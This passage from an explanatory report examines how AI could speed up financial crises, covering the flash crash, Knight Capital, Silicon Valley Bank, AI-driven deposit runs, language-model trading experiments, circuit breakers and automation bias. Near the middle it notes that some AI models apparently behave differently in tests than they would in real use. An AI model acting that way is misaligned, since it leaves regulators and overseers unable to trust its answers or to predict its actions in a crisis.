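That fallback disappears if all ten banks fail together, for instance because they share a supplier or a model. In one week they would receive 250,000 applications, and their 100 remaining loan officers could decide only 10,000. The other 240,000 applicants would have no other bank to turn to. Suppose this also happens once in 20 years, and the unpaid wages, missed deliveries and bankruptcies cost the economy £4 billion. That averages £200 million a year, more than the £144 million that extra staff at all ten banks would cost. Hiring them would therefore be worthwhile for the economy, even though it would not be for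 any individual bank.

These figures are invented, and if the harm to the economy were less than about £2.9 billion, keeping so many people would cost more than it saved. The example also compares only two extremes, and a smaller team that handled urgent cases might be better value than either. But the conflict between private and public interest doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a bank bears the whole cost of a fallback and receives only part of the benefit. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* makes the general point that firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even when regulators manage the risks at each firm well.

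### What slows the process

Uncertainty about liability is one factor that slows the growth of dependence on AI. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers it unresolved who is accountable, and who compensates the customer, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Until this is settled, firms have good reason to keep a person involved. Some firms also restrict outside agents' access to their customers' accounts.

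Strict regulation would slow the adoption of AI in finance, but clear rules could speed it up by removing the uncertainty that now holds firms back. The FCA plans to develop a framework for AI agents that covers their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Banks are also adding their own controls. According to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, about half of the 13 banks that took part in ECB workshops in 2025 had introduced dedicated policies or committees to oversee AI.

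Worries about suppliers have had less effect. In the 2026 UK survey, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on using third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency. Even so, the third-party share of AI systems rose from 33% in 2024 to 39%.

Old computer systems slow adoption because connecting AI to them is expensive and risky. They also limit dependence while they keep running, since a bank that has not yet replaced its old system can still use it. Caution about using AI with customers also slows adoption. Only 16% of firms in the full UK survey used agents for automated communication with customers, although this would rise to 34% if firms carry out their plans for the next year.

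Many of these forces limit what AI may decide alone, but such limits don't ensure that people can still do the work without it. Suppose a regulator required the bank in the example to have a person approve every loan. Its ten loan officers would each have to approve 500 applications a day, or more than one a minute over eight hours. The bank could comply and still fall 24,000 applications behind if it had to work without AI for a week.

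## When events move faster than people can respond

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a person who supervises an automated system may be too slow to stop it. He compared the problem to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. A machine may act so quickly and irrevocably, he wrote, that "we have not the data to intervene before the action is complete". He concluded that people should be sure, before they start such a machine, that its purpose is the one they really want.

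The warning is as much about information as about time. A supervisor who has an off switch may still be unable to tell, in the seconds available, whether to press it.

Financial firms have already faced events that moved faster than people could respond. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI, and at Silicon Valley Bank depositors moved the money themselves, but these cases show how speed affects a response.

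### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, fifty years after Wiener's essay appeared, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two federal market regulators, published a joint reconstruction of the event that September.

Markets were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The manager used a program set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

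The rule worked badly in a panic. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though hardly anyone wanted to hold the contracts for long.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The futures price falls by about 3% |
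| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers stop trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The exchange had a safeguard that automatically paused trading if the orders waiting to be filled would push the price outside a set range. The five-second pause gave other traders a chance to notice how cheap the contracts were, and buyers came back. The selling program was still running and finished at about 2:51, while prices were rising.

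The pause covered only the futures. Many firms that normally bought and sold individual shares had switched off their systems because they no longer trusted the prices, and some shares briefly traded at one cent or at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

No official could have diagnosed the flash crash of May 6, 2010 while it was happening. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account, and the futures exchange disputed the weight they gave to the selling program. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day that he meant to cancel. The automatic pause in trading didn't depend on knowing any of this, because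 people had decided years earlier what should happen if the price moved in a certain way, and the computers carried out that decision in time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 lasted long enough for people to respond, but they did not know what was wrong.

The SEC described the sequence in a 2013 order. Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. A technician copied it to seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders and missed the eighth, which still held a function that nobody had used since 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders even when customers had received the shares they wanted.

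Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know where the fault was. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Knight's faulty system received 212 customer orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

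From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. If it had, the system could have stopped before anyone understood the fault.

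Knight's staff could not stop the failure in time, but the damage stayed mostly within the firm because its customers could send their orders to other brokers. A group of investors rescued Knight within days with $400 million.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit.

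After markets closed on Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and would try to raise new capital. Customers began urging one another to leave. On Thursday they withdrew $42 billion (Datos Insights, *The Coming Epistemological Crisis Will Test Banking's Trust Infrastructure*), or about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on Friday, but California's regulator closed it that morning. By comparison, customers of Washington Mutual, a much larger bank that failed in September 2008, withdrew $16.7 billion over about ten days.

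Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) notes that observers partly blamed social media and digital banking for the speed of the run. Many of the customers were also start-ups that shared investors, so a warning from one investor could reach dozens of companies.

In the US, a bank facing a run can seek an emergency loan from the Federal Reserve's discount window. To borrow quickly, it must already have signed the documents, pledged collateral, and practised the procedure. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, led by Michael Barr, found that Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral there and had not tested its access in 2022. On the day of the run, the bank could not move its bonds from the institutions holding them to the Federal Reserve fast enough.

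In the gilt crisis, the Bank of England needed two weeks to build a tool for buying index-linked bonds. In this case the central bank already had the tool, but the commercial bank could not use it in time. Faster access might not have saved the bank, because its unrecognised bond losses were about as large as its capital. But it could have given the authorities more time to find a buyer or arrange an orderly closure.

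The authorities did stop the run from spreading. On Sunday 12 March, they guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against bonds at their face value. As in the gilt crisis, a weekend had given officials time to design a response. They may not always get that time, because FedNow, an instant payment service the Federal Reserve opened four months later, runs 24 hours a day, every day of the year.

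### Run or stay

AI could shorten such episodes further by taking over the decision to withdraw or sell. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model this decision using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They predict crises that last minutes or hours.

The original model has a large number of investors, but two banks are enough to show the logic. Suppose banks A and B hold the same kind of bond when bad news arrives, and each has an AI system that decides whether to sell. Keeping the bonds costs a bank £4 million in financing. If both banks keep their bonds, prices hold and each receives £10 million, for a profit of £6 million. If either sells, the price collapses, and a bank that keeps its bonds loses the £4 million. A bank that sells at once breaks even. Each cell shows A's profit and then B's,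 in millions of pounds.

| | B stays | B runs |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 6, 6 | −4, 0 |
| **A runs** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If B is going to stay, A does better by staying. If B is going to run, A does better by running. Either both banks stay or both run, and once they have settled on one of these outcomes, neither gains by changing its decision alone. If p is the probability that B stays, A's expected profit from staying is

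6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 40%. So A's system may sell a bond that both banks consider sound, just because it estimates a 35% chance that B will stay.

In the full model, a crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds what the system can withstand. Danielsson and Uthemann calculate a threshold for that resilience, below which a crisis happens. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, q is the chance that a human investor who runs gets out in time, c is the cost of staying and b is the payment if there is no crisis, the threshold is

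θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)q + μ]

In this model, AI systems that run always get out in time. Suppose people who run succeed half the time and c/b is 0.4, as in the two-bank example. Without AI, a crisis occurs if the market cannot withstand a run by 20% of investors. The threshold rises to 30% with equal numbers of people and AI systems, and to 40% with AI systems alone. A market that can withstand a run by 25% of investors would be safe without AI but not in the other two cases. The bonds are no worse in the markets with AI, but running pays better when escape is certain, and investors have a stronger reason to run when others are likely to.

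Speed is one of three mechanisms in the paper. Another is shared information, which can lead AI systems to join a run at the same moment without communicating, a form of common-model risk. The third, better information, leaves the threshold unchanged but makes behaviour near it more abrupt. Fewer investors sell needlessly when the system is sound, but nearly all of them sell when it is not.

The prediction of crises lasting minutes is weaker than the rest of the argument. The model includes a chance of escaping in time but not the length of a crisis, so the equations do not imply shorter crises. Danielsson and Uthemann base the prediction instead on how fast AI can trade and on events like the flash crash. Their conclusion also applies only where firms let AI make the decision, and so far few do.

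In the same game, an intervention has to make staying the better choice whatever the other bank does. Suppose the central bank has promised to lend on such good terms that a bank earns £1 million by staying even if the other runs. Neither bank then has a reason to sell. But the promise works only if it comes before the systems decide. If both systems sell at 10:00 and officials announce the loan at 15:00, the price has already collapsed. This is one reason Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have lending facilities that operate automatically.

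### Michael Barr's warning about deposits

Barr applied a similar argument to ordinary bank accounts in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech he gave on 16 November. Customers who lose confidence in a bank now have to move their money themselves. An AI agent could detect a better interest rate or a sign of weakness and move the money at once. According to *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (Charles, 2026), Barr spoke of "runs that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to manage their cash in the usual ways or for regulators to intervene.

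Barr also said that major banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the banks could not verify that the customers had agreed. In a run, a bank would have to decide within minutes whether thousands of such instructions were genuine. Blocking genuine ones might confirm customers' fears, and accepting false ones would lose customers' money. He wanted strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

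This concern predates the current AI agents. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described tools that would move deposits between banks under rules set by the customer, based on factors such as the interest rate or the perceived safety of the bank. It noted that identity checks might not stop such a tool from opening new accounts once the customer had uploaded the documents.

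The counterarguments mostly concern timing. Crosman pointed to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Curinos' *How AI Agents Could Reshape Competition for Bank Deposits* also describes fully automatic money movement as some way off. It lists the models' probabilistic reasoning as one obstacle, because customers and regulators would want guardrails before handing over such decisions. CeFPro's *Bank Executives Push Back Against AI Deposit Flight Fears* reports that executives at several large US banks have dismissed the fear that agents would force banks to pay more interest. Even if they are right, their banks could still be vulnerable to a run.

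Transfer limits can also slow a run, but they restrain households more than companies, whose deposits pose the greater danger. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion in deposits, of which $20 billion belongs to a million households with $20,000 each and $80 billion belongs to 5,000 companies with $16 million each. If households can transfer at most $10,000 a day, their agents can remove no more than $10 billion on the first day. But the bank cannot hold companies to a similar limit, because they have to pay wages and suppliers. The companies' deposits are also mostly uninsured, and Curinos expects agents to have the greatest effect on large uninsured balances. Customers with such balances drove the run on Silicon Valley Bank.

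It is reasonable to argue that inertia keeps customers from moving their deposits today. That argument would weaken if AI agents became popular, because a customer would need to overcome inertia only once, when setting the agent's rule for moving money. But some agents might make runs less likely. An agent that spread a customer's savings across several banks, keeping each account below the insured limit, would remove much of the customer's reason to join a run.

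Firms can also restrict agents from the start. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes accounts at the broker Robinhood that keep an agent's money separate from the customer's other funds, limit what the agent can do, and include a kill switch to stop it immediately. An agent given $500 in such an account can contribute little to a run.

### What happens when language models trade

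Since no AI-driven run has occurred, researchers have put language models in artificial markets and recorded their decisions. In the most detailed of these experiments, the Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether models herd, which means ignoring their own information to follow other traders. It found evidence against the common fear that they do.

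Hansen and Lee gave four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon the instructions from an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals and published in 2009. In the experiment, traders buy or sell an asset that starts at a price of 50 and may turn out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private signal, white for a rise and blue for a fall, that is correct 70% of the time.

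In one version of the game, everybody knows that the asset's value has changed, and traders always do best to follow their own signals. The models did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, traders with a signal know that the value has changed, but the market maker, who sets the price, does not. The price therefore reacts too slowly to trades, and traders can profit from herding, which means following earlier traders even against their own signals. The models never herded, and they followed their signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for people.

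The models avoided herding by making a mistake, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds. In one round, most earlier traders had bought and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, valued the asset at 30 based on a blue signal and decided to sell. It left out the information in the earlier purchases. With that information included, the asset was worth 83, so the model should have bought.

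A bank would probably correct such an error, since it costs money. Hansen and Lee (2026) later presented the work in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, which shows what happened when they told the models how to maximise profit. The table covers the version in which herding can be profitable.

| Share of decisions | Professionals | Models | Models told how to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
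| Followed their own signal consistently | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Traded the same way whatever the signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
| Of which herded | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

The models' average expected profit almost quadrupled, although they still herded in only a little over half of the cases where herding would have been profitable. But whether they herded depended heavily on a few lines of instructions, so the result for untrained models is weak evidence of how the systems that a profit-seeking firm would use would behave. Profitable herding can bring prices closer to an asset's true value, but it can also concentrate sales and make a fire sale worse.

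The colours used to present the news also had a surprisingly large effect. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals in almost 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee reversed the colours, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. In the version where following the signal is always best, Meta's model did so 98% of the time and Amazon's only 38%.

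Liu (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a discussion of the study, questions how well the game represents a market. Almost everything an AI system reads is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal. If ten systems read the same news and all sell, the price would still fall, but this would not be herding under Hansen and Lee's definition because none of the systems is ignoring its own information. Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, and that in practice people and AI will often decide together. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind those firms can use now.

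Larger simulations produce more problems. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) surveys several, including TwinMarket, in which up to 1,000 simulated investors reproduced the large price swings of real markets and optimistic beliefs grew into bubbles. In another experiment, models copied analysts' ratings when the text they were given included them. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models traded with biases also seen in human investors, and that changing their instructions could make the market more stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that it is hard to predict whether a market of such agents will form a bubble.

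Simulations of bank runs often use language models to stand in for human customers. In Rajan and Ruaño's *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), a model generates the decisions of depositors who differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much they rely on what others say. The depositors communicate through a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023. The simulated bank pays withdrawals from its cash first, then sells assets at a discount, and can process a limited number of requests at a time. *Bank Run, Interrupted* shows simulated customers a viral post that spreads panic, followed by different messages from their bank, and checks their answers against those of real people. Such work can help a bank prepare for a run by people, but it does not show how an AI agent with access to an account would behave, because managing a customer's money is a different task from imitating a frightened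 customer.

Simulations are good for finding out what changes behaviour, because a researcher can run the same market a hundred times and alter only the instructions, the models or the speed of trading. They are poor at showing how likely a crisis is or how many minutes it would last, because the researcher chooses the rules of the market and how much money each agent has. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which studies coordination failures among simulated agents, states that its results are not forecasts of real crises.

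The largest gap in the research is how AI agents behave under market stress, which matters most for intervention. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether agents herd more when markets are in trouble. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that no study it reviewed had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

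Central banks hope to fill part of this gap with a simulation called Project Logos. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. According to a BIS poster, also titled *Project Logos*, the researchers plan to compare the models with simpler programs that follow fixed rules, look for the causes of similar behaviour, and test possible interventions and the effects of stress. They have not yet published results.

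### Circuit breakers

The five-second pause in 2010 was triggered by a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading automatically when prices move beyond a set limit. US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops share trading across the country for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day.

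Regulators added rules for individual shares after the flash crash. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes.

A trading halt gives people more time to respond by postponing the damage. During the halt, traders can check whether there is real news, and firms can find cash for their lenders. Trading usually restarts with an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can trade, so sellers no longer have to accept whatever the fastest buyer offers.

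The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. This is useful evidence but not proof, because nobody can know how the market would have behaved without them, and the Federal Reserve was also intervening on a huge scale that month.

Halts can also make matters worse. Traders who expect one may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Hui Chen and colleagues showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how it can arise even when every trader is rational. China seems to have experienced it in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The two limits were so close together that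 traders who had not sold before the first halt had a strong reason to sell quickly before the second. On 7 January, trading stopped within 15 minutes of the opening. When it resumed, prices reached the 7% limit in about a minute. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

Too many separate halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. With so many prices missing, traders struggled to value funds that held those shares.

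Bank withdrawals are harder to pause than share trading. A share's price can fall until somebody wants to buy it, and an auction can help find that price. A deposit has a fixed value, and its owner wants to know whether the bank can pay it. If the bank stops withdrawals, its customers may conclude that it cannot pay, and customers of similar banks may conclude the same about theirs.

A US rule allowed some money market funds, which people use much like bank accounts, to suspend withdrawals when their most easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. Lei Li and colleagues found that in March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to that level, trying to get their money out before withdrawals were suspended. The SEC abolished the rule in 2023.

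Governments have sometimes closed all their banks at once. President Roosevelt did so for a week in March 1933, and many Americans brought their money back when officials allowed the sound banks to reopen. Greece closed its banks for three weeks in 2015 and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. A closure can stop a run, but people and firms lose access to money they need, and the authorities have to use the time to make the banks trustworthy again.

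Payments are harder still to pause, because each one may depend on another. If ten firms are each waiting for £1 million from the firm before them, stopping the first payment can leave £10 million unpaid. An investor can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a firm whose payment arrives after the deadline may be in default. For payments and deposits, slowing down unusual transfers, or only those that agents start, is probably better than stopping everything.

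Circuit breakers also miss failures that do not move prices far. Knight Capital bought some shares and sold others in 154 stocks, so the market as a whole did not fall enough to trigger a halt, and Knight needed a limit on its own orders instead.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden suggested that simulation research could explore whether markets need market-wide safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. These would be hard to implement. Gilts and most other bonds trade directly between dealers and their clients, so no single exchange can halt them. To stop only the AI systems, the authorities would need to know which orders came from them, and stopping them would remove buyers as well as sellers. In 2010, some of the most absurd share prices appeared after automated traders had withdrawn.

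The authorities would also have to decide, while prices were still falling, that AI was at fault. An ordinary circuit breaker doesn't require that judgment because it responds only to price.

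## Judging a crisis when AI does the analysis

A timely intervention can still fail if officials misjudge the problem. A central bank official deciding whether to lend has to work out which firms are insolvent (they owe more than they own), which are only short of cash, and where the trouble will spread. AI may come to make the decisions that the official is trying to predict, and it may also produce the official's own analysis.

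### What a crisis manager has to judge

Suppose a bank owes £92 billion and has assets worth £100 billion, of which £4 billion is cash. Depositors want £10 billion by this evening. The bank is solvent, and an emergency loan of £6 billion against its other assets would cover the rest of the withdrawals. But if £10 billion of its loans to customers will never be repaid, its assets are worth only £90 billion, £2 billion less than it owes. The emergency loan would then let the first depositors withdraw all their money, which would increase the losses of those who stayed.

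Losses on loans emerge over years, so the official has to estimate them. The bank's losses also depend on what other firms do. If half of the bank's £100 billion in assets are bonds and other banks' sales push bond prices down by 16%, the bank loses £8 billion, enough to wipe out its capital.

In 2022 the Bank of England's staff learned about forced sales by telephoning fund managers. If an AI system manages a fund's bonds, the fund's owners may not know what the system will sell if prices fall further. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) suggests connecting the authority's AI to the firms' systems. The authority could then ask each system how it would react to a 10% fall in prices, without seeing the firm's data. This could be faster and more complete than a round of calls. But the answers are useful only if the systems would behave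 as their answers indicate in a real crisis, and Breeden points to evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests.

### Why crises are hard to learn from

In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue that AI suits the daily supervision of banks much better than the management of crises. In daily supervision, data are plentiful, the rules rarely change, and mistakes do little damage.

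A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in about one year out of 43. Data from 38 countries over 50 years would contain 1,900 annual observations but only about 44 crisis years, many of them from the same few international crises. An AI model would therefore have far fewer examples to learn from than a model that detects card fraud, which can learn from more than 44 cases in a day.

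Each crisis also differs from the last, even though the basic weaknesses recur. Firms borrow heavily, rush for safe assets under stress, and can't tell which of their trading partners are sound. Authorities usually fix whatever caused the previous crisis, so the next one tends to start in a part of the financial system they aren't watching.

Officials often recognise which data were relevant only after a crisis. Before 2008, banks packaged risky US mortgages into securities and kept the slices whose risks they modelled poorly. Danielsson and Uthemann think it was practically impossible to identify this danger beforehand among the enormous number of possible warning signs. Nobody had collected some of the necessary data, and officials could not legally combine much of the rest.

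Even a pattern that appears in the data may break down once policymakers act on it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose bank lending has usually fallen before a crisis, and a central bank starts offering cheap loans whenever lending falls. Banks may then cut lending to get those loans, so a fall in lending would no longer be a reliable sign of a crisis.

Finally, an AI system needs a goal, but in a severe crisis people are still arguing about what it should be. Ministers and central bankers have to weigh the interests of taxpayers against those of depositors and shareholders, sometimes under emergency laws. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Sweden's 1992 decision to split troubled banks into good and bad banks as a creative solution that came from people.

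They conclude that AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most, which they call "wrong-way risk". They expect officials who see AI succeed at easy, frequent tasks to trust it with harder ones until it reaches a task it can't do.

Much of this applies to people too, as Danielsson and Uthemann accept. Human analysts can't study data that nobody collected either, and most experts did not foresee the 2008 crisis. The argument therefore shows that AI has no special advantage in a new kind of crisis, but not that it would do worse than people. The claim that it would do worse depends on AI being poor at reasoning about unfamiliar situations. Danielsson and Uthemann described the AI of 2024 as matching patterns without understanding them, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

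### What forecasting tests show

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as professionals. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI programs answer the same questions. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. According to Metaculus, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

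The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human predictions in that comparison are from 2024.

Few of these questions are about events like a financial crisis. Typical ones in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. At one crisis year in 43, a given country has a less than 1% chance of a crisis beginning during a four-month tournament. Metaculus also tells its own AI programs that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is good advice for most questions but could mislead the programs at the start of a crisis.

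Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that by 11 August no forecaster on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. Relying on the market price is sensible when the market works well, but in a fire sale the official has to decide whether the price is wrong.

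Real history contains too few rare events to test a forecaster properly, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds. In one test, based on the computer game SimCity, the researchers paused a city, gave 24 language models a report on it and asked what would happen next. They then replayed the city 1,000 times from the same moment to find the true probability of each event. For 940 rare events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. All the models overestimated how likely these events were, though the more capable ones did so by less.

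Exaggeration matters because even a good warning system produces many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose a system detects 90% of crises and raises a false alarm in 10% of calm years. With one crisis year in 43, the chance that a warning is correct is

(0.9 × 1/43) / (0.9 × 1/43 + 0.1 × 42/43) ≈ 18%

More than four out of five warnings would be false, so an official would have to judge which to believe. A forecaster who never predicted a crisis would be right in 98% of years but would miss every crisis.

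AI can also make the opposite mistake of forecasting that a boom will continue. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models five years of house prices from 19 US metropolitan areas, ending in December 2005, without telling them what the numbers represented. The models had to forecast up to three years ahead, a period that included the start of the housing crash. The more capable models did worse because their highest estimates extended the boom further. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.67, where −1 would mean that a more capable model always did worse than a less capable one. A common way of scoring forecasts, based only on whether an outcome passes one threshold, can hide this failure.

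When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the numbers were house prices, the pattern largely disappeared. But similar information did not help with hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis 46 of the 48 times they were asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation. It still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

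Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because they knew the growth had ended abruptly, so the results don't show how often AI would fail this way. The pattern had first appeared in a strategy game, but when Lee and colleagues tested forecasts in the same game six months later, the more capable models did better even over long periods. Both teams mostly limited how long the models could reason, and stronger models have appeared since.

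Skill at forecasting ordinary events therefore seems to carry over only partly to rare crises. More capable models are usually better at judging rare events too, but a model that matches professionals at forecasting Tesla's deliveries may still badly misjudge the odds of a banking crisis. It is unknown whether people would do better, because these tests of rare events included no human forecasters.

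### Automation bias

Officials can still reject bad advice from AI in a crisis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes them less likely to do so.

In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested how people use AI advice in an online experiment that rewarded good decisions and required no specialist knowledge. Participants who knew their advice came from AI relied on it too much. They followed it even when it contradicted both the information in front of them and their own assessment. This often made them worse off and also harmed third parties.

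This habit is most harmful in a crisis. Suppose an official working alone correctly judges whether a bank is solvent 80% of the time, both in calm times and in crises. An AI system is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 50% of those in a new kind of crisis. If the official always accepts the AI's advice, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% in calm times but falls to 50% in the crisis.

Central bankers are specialists and might be more sceptical than the participants in an online experiment, but learning when to distrust an AI system takes practice. An analyst who checks payments for fraud sees many cases and can often find out later which warnings were right. A crisis manager may face only one or two systemic crises in a career, and so has little chance to learn when the AI tends to be wrong. Recognising its errors will be harder still if officials lose their own skills through lack of practice.

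Having AI explain its advice may not prevent people from relying on it too much in a crisis. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard, and crisis decisions are mostly hard.

People can also trust AI too little. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person once they learn of its errors. If four out of five warnings from an AI system are false, officials may well ignore the correct one.

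### Why approval is not control

Banks can promise that a person will approve everything their AI systems do, but that person may not have time to check it all properly. Suppose a system proposes 3,000 transactions in an eight-hour day, and 30 of them are wrong. An employee approving them all has less than ten seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the employee can check only 96 transactions, or about 3%. A random selection of that size would include, on average, about one of the 30 errors. The AI could instead select the transactions it is least sure about, but the employee would then miss errors in the ones it is confident about.

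Approving transactions one at a time can also hide their combined effect. A single £2 million bond sale may be reasonable, but 3,000 of them come to £6 billion and could push down the price for everyone.

This arithmetic supports Breeden's view that keeping a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. She added that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that firms might need more sophisticated ways of governing them and holding people accountable. Danielsson and Uthemann say that competition also discourages firms from requiring human approval, because a firm that removes people from the process can act faster than its rivals.

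Approval works better for a few large decisions. In 2022 the Bank of England's staff and committees had a night and a morning to consider a single programme of gilt purchases. They could have questioned an AI system's plan in the same way.

### What AI could help authorities see

AI could also give authorities information they now lack. It is probably most useful for finding insolvent banks, because there are many past failures to learn from. *Failing Banks* (2025), a study of US banks since 1863, shows that fairly simple statistical models can predict individual failures from banks' accounts. It measures accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a bank that later failed as riskier than one that survived. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 77% and 95% on data not used to build them, depending on the period and method. Models that predict whole financial crises typically score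 only 65% to 75%, even on the data used to build them.

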